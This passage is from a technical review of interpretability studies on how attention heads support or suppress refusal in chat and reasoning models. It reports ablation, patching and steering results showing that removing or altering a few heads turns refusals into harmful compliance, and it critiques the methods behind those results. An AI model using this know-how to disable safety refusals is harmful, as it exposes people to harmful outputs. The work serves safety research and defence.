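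The researchers first patched the whole residual stream, one layer and position at a time, from runs on harmful requests into runs on harmless ones. Some strong effects were unsurprising, because patching at the object's position in early layers replaces the object itself, and patching at the last position in late layers replaces the model's output. They also found an effect in layers 5 to 15 at a template token after the instruction. When they patched layer 9 there, the model refused to explain how to make a pie while still treating the request as one about a pie.

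Most of the effect at that token came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and the researchers picked out six. When they patched all six, the model offered to help with the pie but declined to provide a recipe with illegal ingredients. When they doubled the six heads' outputs, it refused outright. However, the model still strongly refused harmful requests when the researchers tried to suppress these heads.

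The six heads therefore appear sufficient for refusal, at least when amplified, but not necessary. This is consistent with several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from 32 short prompts and one kind of harm, though four of the heads also turned up with other prompt templates.

### Ablation and the choice of replacement

Ablation can be treated as a special case of patching in which the replacement doesn't come from a matched run. If a component writes $a$, the common replacements are:

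| Ablation | Replacement for $a$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | The component's average output over a reference set |
| Resampled | Its output on another input, chosen at random |
| Scaled-down | $\lambda a$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 |

Patching and ablation can identify different heads. In the earlier example, ten supporting heads weaken with reasoning and an eleventh always writes −2. Ablating the eleventh head raises the refusal score by 2, or 40 per cent of the gap of 5. Patching in its output from the run without reasoning has no effect, because its output is the same in both runs. Patching one supporting head in the same way raises its output from 0.2 to 0.7 and restores 10 per cent of the gap, and patching all ten restores the whole gap.

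The result of mean ablation also depends on the reference set. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the refusal score on every harmful request. Replacing its output with its average over harmful requests leaves the score unchanged, because that average also adds 0.5. Zero ablation lowers the score by 0.5. If the head adds 0.1 on harmless requests, replacing its output with the harmless average lowers the score by 0.4. A reader who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the head plays no part in refusal.

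Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why some replacements can do more damage than others. Ablation deletes information the component carried about the input, but the replacement may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant output that harms the model least, a method they call optimal ablation.

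Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model has to supply "John". For the median component, optimal ablation had only 11.1 per cent of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that of resampled ablation and 33.0 per cent of that of mean ablation. Much of the components' apparent importance under the other methods therefore came from the disruption caused by the replacement values. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation too aggressive. When the researchers cut a model down to the parts needed for one task, they had to keep more components under zero ablation to maintain good performance.

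Scaling down a component's output is gentler than removing it, because some of the usual signal remains. But halving a head's output doesn't necessarily halve its effect on refusal, since later components may respond only when the signal crosses a threshold.

### When later components compensate

An ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another could compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect, known as self-repair, after ablating single heads in several families of models. They measured it by comparing the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE), which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

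$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it removes this entire contribution but lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The ablation alone would make the head seem to contribute only 0.2.

Part of the self-repair occurs because a transformer divides its final vector by a factor proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so dividing by the smaller factor makes everything that remains larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30 per cent of self-repair to this effect on average, though they call the estimate rough. Zero-ablating a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small model, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

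Self-repair can also happen because some later neurons normally cancel part of what earlier components write. Suppose an early head adds 1 to the refusal score, and a later neuron writes −0.7 in response. If ablating the head also stops the cancellation, the score falls by only 0.3. This makes suppressing components harder to identify, because a component that subtracts from refusal may do so routinely whenever the refusal signal is strong.

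Self-repair could also explain why suppressing the six Llama-2 heads did not stop refusals. Other routes may have been active all along, or later components may have compensated for the loss. Rushing and Nanda argue that ablation should usually still reveal very important heads, because self-repair is incomplete on average. But the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. So finding no change in behavior after ablating a head is fairly weak evidence that the head doesn't matter, especially if its measured effect is close to the cutoff.

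### Unnatural states and random controls

Patching inserts an activation from one run into another, which creates a combination the model may never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods produce such unnatural states. These states can be harmless, but they can also activate pathways that play no part in the model's normal behaviour. A patch that activates such a pathway might restore refusal without revealing how the model ordinarily refuses.

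Researchers disagree about how often a patch to part of an activation succeeds through a dormant pathway. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen, while Wu and colleagues disputed how common it is in practice. The paper also cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow as the two states become less alike. This is a particular concern for overrides because a state from a long reasoning run may be very different from one in a run without reasoning.

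Zhang and Nanda showed how much the choice of runs can matter, using the same naming task in GPT-2 small. They created the second run either by swapping one name for the other or by adding random noise to a name's embedding. In ordinary runs, the heads that copy the right name gave it 58 per cent of their attention. After a swap, these heads kept the same pattern with the names' roles reversed. After noise, they gave the two names 26 and 21 per cent. Restoring a group of earlier heads recovered the full score in the swapped runs but only about half of it in the noisy ones. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing text with similar, natural text where possible.

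Removing any large set of components will harm a model somewhat, so a drop in refusals after ablating ten chosen heads shows little about those heads unless ablating ten random heads has a smaller effect. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used this kind of random control on six tasks unrelated to safety. For each task, they ablated components chosen with fast approximations to patching, then ablated a random set of the same size with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Removing the chosen components did more damage on most tasks.

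However, the chosen components were not specific to their tasks. Removing the components chosen for another task did nearly as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points depending on the scoring method. In one model, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks, which probably do general work. A study of refusal should therefore also measure how the same ablation affects harmless tasks. Otherwise, researchers could identify components as a refusal mechanism when the model needs them for nearly everything.

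Searching through many components also produces chance findings. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Qwen3-4B has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in total, so if their measured effects were only normally distributed noise, about 54 would pass that test. Repeating the experiment on new requests should eliminate most of them.

### Choosing the runs for an override

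To study an override, researchers can choose from several pairs of runs, which isolate different parts of the change:

| Pair of runs | What differs | What a successful patch can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | The request and its outcome | Components that help to recognise harm or to refuse |
| Same request with and without reasoning | The trace, the mode and the outcome | Components whose output changes when the model reasons |
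| Same request with two sampled traces | The words of the trace and the outcome | Components that carry the difference between the traces |

Comparing harmful and harmless requests, as in the Llama-2 experiments, helps researchers find refusal heads. But such a head might behave the same way with and without reasoning. To show that it contributes to an override, researchers must also examine it in a run where reasoning changes the outcome.

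Running the same request with and without reasoning tests this more directly. With a model such as Qwen3, researchers can select requests that it refuses with thinking off but answers harmfully with thinking on. Each of the model's internal states depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so if the two prompts are identical up to the thinking block, the states are too. Patching at the user's text would therefore change nothing. It is better to patch at the end-of-thinking tokens, which appear in both runs because they also close the empty block when thinking is off.

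A difference at those tokens may still have several causes. Regardless of what the trace contains, a head might write a weaker refusal signal because the request is farther away or because the two modes were trained separately.

Comparing two reasoning traces sampled for the same request avoids the need to patch between runs with thinking on and thinking off. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so one trace may end in refusal and another in harmful compliance. Patching between the two can identify components that carry whatever makes the outcomes differ. This works only when the outcome varies, so it leaves out requests that the model always answers after reasoning, which may include the clearest cases of reasoning overriding refusal. Showing that the model would refuse without reasoning still requires a run with thinking off.

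The last two pairings work best together. If a head's output changes when thinking is switched on and also differs between refusing and complying traces, the head is a stronger candidate than one found in only one comparison. Researchers can also patch between models trained in different ways, but then the weights differ too.

### Traces with no matching positions

The Llama-2 prompts shared one sentence form, so a position in one prompt had a clear counterpart in another. Two reasoning traces rarely match like this. At token 150, one trace may describe the risk of a request while the other outlines an answer. Copying a head's output between those positions changes the topic and wording along with anything related to refusal. Matching positions by percentage of trace length doesn't help, because the halfway points of two traces can also contain different steps of an argument. A head's attention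 weights don't transfer directly between runs either, because there is one weight for each token up to the current position and the number of tokens differs.

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) dealt with unequal lengths in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They studied general questions and did not test safety. They first measured how strongly the final answer's tokens attended to the reasoning trace, and called the ten highest-scoring heads in each model Reasoning-Focus Heads. These were mostly in the middle layers. In several examples, the head's attention moved along the trace as the model wrote its answer, which suggests that the head was following the reasoning step by step.

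A high attention weight shows where a head reads, but not whether what it writes affects the answer. Some early heads also scored highly, but only because they spread their attention almost evenly and the trace was long. Zhang, Lin and colleagues did not patch individual heads, so they did not show that the Reasoning-Focus Heads carry information from the trace to the answer.

Their patching experiment instead used the residual stream. They paired questions with opposite answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. After each model wrote its traces and answers, the researchers gave them standard endings and added padding tokens to make the lengths match. This left 59 usable pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, 67 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 22 for the smallest.

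Patching the token that named the answer in the trace's closing phrase raised the restored share to about 0.5. This effect faded in the middle layers, at about the depth where patching the last tokens before the final answer began to have an effect. This suggests that information moves from the trace to the answer in those layers, which are also roughly where the Reasoning-Focus Heads are.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that changing the activations of key reasoning tokens can flip the final answer. Yet a restored share of 0.5 doesn't always produce a flip. If the two original scores are 3 and −2, the midpoint is 0.5 and the preferred answer changes, but if they are 2 and −3, the midpoint is −0.5 and it stays the same. The patched token also named the conclusion. When a model reasons about a harmful request, its decision to comply may instead build up over several sentences, with no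 single token to replace. The experiment shows that activations in a reasoning trace can influence an answer, but we don't yet know whether patching can trace an override in the same way.

### When the first token misses the outcome

A score based on the first token takes little compute, but it can miss what the model eventually does. In a reasoning model, the first token is often the "Okay" that opens the trace. Even at the start of the final answer, "I" can begin either a refusal or an offer to help, and some harmful answers open with a warning. After the six-head patch in Llama-2, the reply first offered to help, then declined part of an imagined request.

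A patch at the last end-of-thinking token may also have only a brief effect. Each new answer token can attend to the original reasoning trace, so the model might begin an apology and then return to the arguments for complying. Researchers must choose between patching only that position and intervening throughout the answer, which test different claims.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures such as the logit difference for exploratory searches, because several components may each contribute a little. Counting refusals would miss most of these contributions, or attribute the whole effect to whichever component tipped the outcome. Counts are better suited to confirming a result. To confirm an override, the researcher lets the patched model write a complete answer and judges whether it is harmful. If the patch is in the middle of the reasoning trace, the researcher also has to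 regenerate the rest of the trace, preferably several times, before comparing harmful-compliance rates.

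## Attention heads that support refusal in ordinary chat models

Most of what researchers know about attention heads and refusal comes from chat models that answer without a reasoning trace. The computation that determines whether these models refuse happens before they generate any text, so researchers can test every head at one token position. They usually score each head, remove the highest-scoring heads, and count how many harmful requests the model then answers.

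### The Safety Head Important Score

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, introduced an early version of this experiment. Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after ablating head $h$ on a harmful request $q$:

$$\text{Ships}(q,h)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta\setminus h)\big)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p_{\setminus h}(v)}$$

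Here $\theta$ is the intact model, $\theta\setminus h$ is the model with head $h$ ablated, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

Ships measures how much ablating a head changes the reply, but not whether the change makes refusal more or less likely. For example, suppose a model starts its reply with a refusal word with probability 0.9, and all other words count as a single alternative. A head scores 0.37 if ablating it lowers that probability to 0.5. A head that had been working against refusal still scores 0.14 if ablating it raises the probability to 0.99.

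Zhou and colleagues argue that any departure from the usual refusal suggests a shift towards compliance, because aligned models refuse harmful requests so consistently. This is reasonable for a model that almost always refuses, since refusal can hardly become more likely. It is riskier for a model that often complies, because the change could also be towards refusal, and a study of overrides has to start with such a model.

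They tested the score on Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, two chat models built on the same base model, using three sets of harmful requests. For each request, they ablated the head with the highest score. When the requests were in a simple template, Llama-2's average rate of compliance with them rose from 4 to 64 per cent, although one head holds only about 0.006 per cent of the parameters. Vicuna's rose from 27 to 55 per cent.

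### Sahara's search for groups of heads

The best head for one request may not matter for another, so Zhou and colleagues also defined a score for a whole set of requests $Q$. They stacked the model's last-layer states into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to extract the main patterns of variation across the requests. They did this for the intact model, giving $U_\theta$, and again with a head ablated, giving $U_{\mathcal A}$. The score adds up the angles between the leading patterns:

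$$\text{Ships}(Q,h)=\sum_{r=1}^{r_{\text{main}}}\cos^{-1}\!\Big(\sigma_r\big(U_\theta^{(r)},U_{\mathcal A}^{(r)}\big)\Big)$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th singular value from comparing the two. Larger angles mean that ablating the head changed the model's representation of the requests more.

Their search algorithm, Sahara, uses this score to build a group of heads. It starts with an empty group, tries adding each head in the model, and keeps the one that produces the largest change. It then repeats this step, usually stopping at five heads or fewer. The method took about 6 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 850 for generating full answers after every ablation.

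The table shows how far the harmful-compliance rate rose, in percentage points, as the group grew.

| Model | Requests | 1 head | 3 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MaliciousInstruct | 63 | 72 | 66 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | JailbreakBench | 58 | 68 | 63 |
| Vicuna-7b | MaliciousInstruct | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Vicuna-7b | JailbreakBench | 24 | 41 | 36 |

In Llama-2, one head accounts for most of the effect. The rate tended to fall again in larger groups, which the researchers attribute partly to counting nonsensical output as harmless.

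Sahara can miss pairs of heads that compensate for each other. Ablating either head alone changes little, so the search may never add the first one.

### Removing a head and changing its attention

The figures in the table come from an unusual kind of ablation. Zhou and colleagues flattened each chosen head's attention so that position $i$ gave every token up to that point the same weight, $1/i$. The head still writes to the residual stream, but its output is based on an average over those tokens. They also tried shrinking a head's output almost to zero, which is closer to ordinary ablation.

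When heads were chosen for the whole set of requests, shrinking their output changed Llama-2's harmful-compliance rate by −1 to 3 points, while flattening their attention raised it by 58 to 72 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter for refusal because they extract crucial information from the request.

That conclusion fits the numbers, but the comparison has flaws. The ten highest-scoring heads under one ablation barely overlapped with the ten under the other, so the two results may partly describe different heads. Flattening a head also leaves it active, and its unusual output may disturb later layers. Shrinking worked much better when the researchers chose heads separately for each request. With five heads, it raised harmful compliance by 28 points on MaliciousInstruct and 44 on JailbreakBench, so a head's output can matter as well.

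*Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) found a similar contrast for heads that attend strongly to the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message). Removing up to 20 of these heads reversed at most one refusal per model, while changing where attention went reversed many more in two of three models. Removal could have had little effect because other parts of the model took over. But a head can attend to the system prompt without contributing to refusal, so ranking heads by that attention may also have picked some that were never important.

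### Ranking heads by the refusal direction

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by what they write. They projected each head's output $O_h$ at the last token of the prompt onto the refusal direction $r$:

$$s_h=\frac{|O_h\cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

They tested two Llama and two Qwen chat models on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. For each request, they removed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and had a separate safety model judge the answers. The rate of harmful answers rose substantially after a moderate number of removals. In the examples they print, removing 20 to 50 of a model's 784 or 1,024 heads turned refusals into harmful answers. Several heads in Llama-2 ranked near the top for every request.

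This is good evidence that refusal depends on a small share of heads, though that share can still be dozens of heads, whereas Zhou and colleagues needed only one. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a head that adds 2 to the refusal score gets the same rank as a head that subtracts 2, even though removing the second would strengthen refusal. This matters for studying overrides, because a researcher has to keep the sign to find heads that suppress refusal.

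The top heads in the two rankings also sit in different layers, mostly middle and upper ones for Huang and colleagues and mainly early ones for Sahara. Both results can be right, because projection captures only a head's direct effect along the refusal direction, while ablation also captures its indirect effect. For example, an early head might detect a harmful word and write a vector with no component along the refusal direction, and a later head might then convert that vector into refusal. The early head would score zero by projection but high by ablation.

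Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, tried to connect the two by tracing the refusal direction backwards through the heads. At each layer they calculated which input direction the heads would turn into the refusal direction:

$$r^{(l-1)}=\sum_h \big(W_O^{l,h}\,W_V^{l,h}\big)^{\!\top} r^{(l)}$$

This provides a separate direction for measuring early heads. The trace omits the MLP blocks, so it can recover only part of the route.

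The researchers applied the method to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, comparing harmful requests that the models refused with disguised versions that they answered. In each model, about 20 heads contributed less to refusal on the disguised version, and more than 60 per cent of them were in the first four layers. Another 17 heads in Llama-3 and 19 in Llama-2, mostly in layers 5 to 12, responded more strongly to the disguised version, even though the model complied. Ablating this second group reduced average activation in the middle layers by 14 per cent in Llama-3 and 18 per cent in Llama-2. Some heads therefore still signal harm when refusal fails, but other parts of the model also contribute to that signal.

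Yan and colleagues used a different rule to select heads. With thinking switched off, they looked for heads that attended strongly to the empty thinking block when the model read a harmful request. The most influential heads were in the lower layers, and interventions on them supported the idea that they play a role in refusal. A claim that refusal heads sit early or late in a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the heads were selected.

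### Training a model to refuse with missing heads

Huang and colleagues also tried to make refusal depend on more heads. They fine-tuned each model on its own replies to 256 harmful instructions, switching off each head with probability 0.5. They mixed in harmless instructions with every head active to preserve the model's other abilities.

After this training, removing the top-ranked heads raised the rate of harmful answers much more gradually. The models also resisted four methods of disguising harmful requests, which had produced harmful answers 38 to 100 per cent of the time in the original models. After training, these methods worked at most 2 per cent of the time in three models, though one still worked 21 per cent of the time in Qwen2. General test scores changed little, and the models refused harmless requests about as often as before.

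The training probably did spread refusal over more heads, since the models had to learn to refuse with a different half of their heads switched off each time. But the researchers tested this with the same projection ranking they had used to find the concentration. If training had moved refusal into early heads or MLP blocks, which this ranking tends to miss, the curve would have flattened too. They also compared the trained models with the originals, so some of the improvement could come from extra practice at refusing. Fine-tuning without switching off heads, then ablating heads under a different ranking, would separate these explanations.

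### What a drop in refusals can mean

Weaker refusal after a head is removed does not show that the head implements refusal, because the removal may have damaged the model in general. Huang and colleagues found that outputs became too short or incoherent at around 200 removed heads. Their older Qwen model increasingly replied that it was sorry but did not understand the request. Such replies made up none of its answers with 50 heads removed, 36 per cent with 150, and 46 per cent with 200. A count based on phrases such as "I'm sorry" would have classed them as refusals, so refusal would have appeared to recover.

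Zhou and colleagues classified answers by checking for listed phrases, so an evasive answer with none of them would count as harmful, and a harmful answer containing "However" would count as a refusal. They filtered out short and repetitive outputs and found little loss on five general tests after ablating safety heads, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain their main result.

Yin and colleagues provide the clearest control with random heads. When they pushed the outputs of eight selected heads away from refusal, harmful compliance rose from about zero to 95.0 per cent in Llama-3 and 81.6 per cent in Llama-2. Doing the same to about 20 random heads gave only 4.0 and 10.2 per cent, so the effect depended on which heads were changed. But adding a signal against refusal is a stronger intervention than removing the heads' usual contribution, so the experiment shows that these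 heads can stop a refusal without showing that the models need them to refuse.

Another problem is that very different sets of parts can pass the same removal test. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used gradient descent to learn which parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to switch off in order to break refusal while preserving other abilities. It searched over heads, over neurons (single outputs of a weight matrix), and over both together. The intact model gave harmful answers to 0.8 per cent of requests and scored 69.7 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

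| Parts removed | Harmful-compliance rate | Loss on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 5.5 |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 10.4 |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 5.5 |

Removing neurons alone reduced refusal almost as much as removing both neurons and heads, while removing heads alone reduced it least and did the most damage to the model's general abilities. If refusal depends on a chain of steps, breaking any step can stop it, so a successful removal does not show that the other steps are unimportant. Attention heads alone do not seem to fully explain refusal, at least in this model.

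Self-repair can instead hide a head's contribution. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* identifies self-repair as a limit on what ablating heads can achieve in reasoning models.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced an aligned chat model's attention parameters with those of the base model, from before alignment training. The combined model stayed nearly as safe as the aligned one. The highest-scoring heads in Llama-2 and Vicuna overlapped considerably, as one would expect if both models had inherited them from their shared base. "Refusal head" may therefore be a misleading name, since these heads could be supplying information about harm that the base model had already learned to extract, while alignment training taught other parts of the model to turn it into a refusal.

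### What these studies leave open about overrides

These experiments identify heads that help sustain refusal, but none compares how these heads behave with and without a reasoning trace. They therefore cannot show whether reasoning overrides refusal by actively suppressing it or because these heads support it less.

The flattening experiment shows that refusal can fail when a head spreads its attention evenly, as it might over a long trace. But Zhou and colleagues imposed that pattern, and a head left unaltered may keep attending to the request however long the trace becomes. In Yin and colleagues' study, some heads kept signalling harm even when the model complied, much as a reasoning model can call a request harmful in its trace and then answer it. In their experiments, though, the user's prompt had disguised the request, and the model had not reasoned its way into complying.

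These studies also mostly score heads at the end of the prompt, but other heads may carry the refusal signal at the end-of-thinking tokens. Researchers would need to measure the known heads at both positions to find out.

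## Attention heads implicated when reasoning models comply

Two teams have searched for attention heads that affect refusal in reasoning models. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues ranked heads by their output at the end-of-thinking tokens and found some that work against refusal. Yan and colleagues found heads that support refusal, having selected them by where they attend.

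### Scoring a head by what it writes

The end-of-thinking tokens are the same in every run, yet the refusal cliff appears on harmful requests and not on harmless ones, so the difference must come from earlier text. Only attention heads can bring in information from earlier positions. Yin and Leong's team therefore suspected that certain heads draw on the prompt or the trace at the end-of-thinking tokens and suppress refusal.

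To find them, the researchers scored every head separately:

1. They ran the model on a harmful request and its reasoning trace, up to the closing token where the cliff occurs.
2. They took the output of one head and set the outputs of all other heads in its layer to zero.
3. They multiplied the result by the layer's output matrix, which gives the vector that this head alone adds to the residual stream.
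4. They applied the refusal probe to that vector, leaving out the final conversion into a probability.

For head $h$ in layer $i$, the score is

$$s_{i,h}=w^\top \Delta h_{i,h}+b$$

where $\Delta h_{i,h}$ is the vector from step 3, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. A high score means that the head pushes the probe towards refusal, and a low one that it pushes the probe away from it.

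Because the final state is a sum, $w^\top \Delta h_{i,h}$ is the head's direct effect on the probe's logit, apart from rescaling. The constant $b$ belongs in the total only once, but the researchers added it to every head's score. This doesn't change the ranking, but it does move the boundary between supporting and suppressing heads. If $b$ were −0.5, a head that contributed nothing would score −0.5, and a head that added 0.3 towards refusal would score −0.2. The ranking that identifies the most negative heads is therefore more reliable than the sign of any particular score.

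A small fraction of heads, scattered across the deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. The researchers named them Refusal Suppression Heads and deliberately kept the definition loose until they had to choose a cut-off for the ablation.

### Switching off the suppressing heads

Yin and Leong's team ablated each selected head by multiplying its output by a factor $\gamma$, which they set to 0. They then renormalised the output to keep its length stable, because a model can stop producing coherent text if that length changes too much.

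They measured the probe's refusal score at the last closing token on JailbreakBench. They also measured the harmful-compliance rate of the finished answers on JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak, with the safety classifier LlamaGuard-4 as the judge. They tested cut-offs of 1, 3 and 10 per cent, but used only 1 and 3 per cent for full answers because removing many heads could make the text collapse.

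At 10 per cent, the refusal score more than doubled. At 3 per cent, the harmful-compliance rate fell below 10 per cent. The unaltered 8-billion-parameter distilled model (R1-8B) complied with 32.0 per cent of the requests in JailbreakBench and 19.0 per cent of those in WildJailbreak, while the unaltered 7-billion-parameter model (R1-7B) complied with 31.2 and 38.0 per cent respectively.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* does not make it entirely clear whether the 3 per cent is a share of the suppressing heads or of all the heads in the model. The abstract refers to "3% of these heads", meaning the suppressing ones, and a later passage refers to 10 per cent of "the identified attention heads". But the same passage introduces the percentages as the criteria for identifying suppressing heads, which only works if they are shares of all the heads. In that case, 3 per cent is about 24 of R1-7B's 784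 heads or 31 of R1-8B's 1,024. If the percentages are shares of the suppressing heads, a model with 100 such heads would have only three removed. A share of all the heads seems more likely, partly because the worry about collapsing text fits the removal of 78 heads (10 per cent of R1-7B's total) better than the removal of 10 (10 per cent of 100 suppressing heads). But a claim that a handful of heads causes the cliff would require the 3 per cent to be a share of the suppressing heads.

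The paper also reports no control in which random heads were removed, so readers can't tell how much of the drop in harmful answers would have followed from removing any 24 or 31 heads in the deeper layers. The control is especially important here because the paper counts every answer that isn't harmful as a refusal, leaving ambiguous answers aside, so a damaged model that wrote nonsense would appear safer. The paper reports tests of general ability for its fine-tuned models, but not for the models with heads removed.

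Renormalisation is a second reason to run a control. Suppose removing the suppressing heads reduces the norm of a layer's attention output from 10 to 8, and renormalisation scales it back to 10. Every remaining head in that layer, including any that support refusal, then contributes 25 per cent more than before. This amplification might account for some of the recovery. Removing random heads and renormalising in the same way would show how much.

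### From a score to a cause

The head score measures only a head's direct effect, using a probe on the last layer, so it leaves out any effect the head has through later components.

Ablation captures the heads' total effect, so it is the causal test. The more important result is that harmful answers fell, since the way the researchers selected the heads didn't guarantee this. The probe's output also rose, but they had chosen the heads with the most negative effect on its logit, so removing them had to raise the output unless later components compensated. Even a large proportional rise can be a small change in the prediction, because the output is a probability. For example, a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 more than doubles it, but the probe still predicts compliance almost as firmly as before.

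The cliff is at the closing tokens, but the ablation formula applies the factor at every position, so it is unclear where the ablation has its effect. If the heads were already switched off while the model wrote its trace, the trace itself may have changed. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in distilled models, subtle differences in the trace's opening sentence can fully determine whether the model refuses. An ablation could therefore restore refusal by changing that sentence, thousands of steps before the tokens where the researchers scored the heads. Removing the heads only at the closing tokens, after an unaltered trace, would be a cleaner test.

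Even a head that writes against refusal at the closing tokens may not be specialised for that. The probe learned to separate refusals from ordinary answers to harmless questions, so a head that promotes the usual opening of a helpful answer would push the state towards ordinary answers and get a negative score. It might do this on every request. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern at the start of the trace, where refusal words fell in the deep layers whether or not the model later refused. Linking the suppressing heads to overrides would require showing that they write more strongly against refusal in runs where the model complies than in runs where the same model refuses.

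*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) provides the missing control, ablation of random heads, in a simpler setting. It tested chat models on questions about hazardous knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B mostly refuses these as open questions but answers them in a multiple-choice format. The researchers ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letter, in roughly the last eight of the model's 32 layers. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating ten random heads from the same layers barely changed either probability.

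Late heads can therefore reduce refusal in a way that random heads from the same layers don't. However, the recovery was small, and even smaller in Qwen3-8B. The heads also might not oppose refusal at all. They promote a letter, and since the probabilities of all next tokens sum to one, making that letter less likely makes other tokens more likely. The Refusal Suppression Heads could likewise promote an answer instead of cancelling a refusal.

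Yin and Leong's team expect some readers to "remain unconvinced" and grant that this doubt would be justified. They give two scientific reasons, superposition and self-repair. Superposition means that a single activation can combine signals for several unrelated tasks, so removing a head may damage abilities unrelated to safety. Their practical reason is that existing software for running models doesn't make it easy to switch off single heads. They acknowledge that they looked mainly at attention heads and left MLP blocks and interactions between layers largely unexplored. This could be an important gap, since *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that MLP blocks in late layers also contribute to its measures of refusal, most visibly when a model declines for lack of knowledge.

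The ablation gives reasonable evidence that some deep heads suppress refusal in the distilled models. The evidence that these heads cause the cliff is weaker, because that claim needs a random control and a position-specific ablation, and the paper reports neither.

### Cliff-as-a-Judge

The same paper used the cliff to choose training data. Fine-tuning a model on examples of good refusals can make it refuse more reliably, but training on large datasets is slow and can weaken the model's other abilities. Yin and Leong's team supposed that a model that already detects harm during its reasoning might need only a few well-chosen examples.

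For each training request, they computed a misalignment score

$$\text{MS}=I-I'$$

where $I$ is the refusal score on the plateau, during the reasoning, and $I'$ is the score at the end. A request with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.1 gets 0.8, while a request with 0.9 and 0.85 gets 0.05. Their method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, keeps the requests with the highest scores and fine-tunes the whole model on them. They drew these from a WildJailbreak training set of 40,000 examples and kept 700.

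They compared the method with training on all the data, with keeping unsafe cases found by keyword matching, and with using a language model to identify unsafe cases. The table gives harmful-compliance rates, along with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, R1-8B / R1-7B | WildJailbreak, R1-8B / R1-7B | MMLU-Pro, R1-8B / R1-7B |
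|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| Keyword matching | 21,566 | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% | 40.8% / 43.4% |
| Language model as judge | 5,616 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| Cliff-as-a-Judge | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

With 700 training examples, harmful compliance on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0 to 5.0 per cent in R1-8B and from 31.2 to 3.0 per cent in R1-7B. Compliance was slightly higher than with the larger training sets in nearly every comparison, but the models kept slightly more of their MMLU-Pro score. JailbreakBench is the more informative of the two safety tests because the training examples came from the same collection as the WildJailbreak test.

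The paper's table doesn't compare the selected examples with 700 chosen at random from the same 40,000, which would be a fair test of the selection method. Every alternative in the table uses at least eight times as much data. The results show that 700 examples can be enough, but not that choosing them by the size of the cliff works better than choosing them at random.

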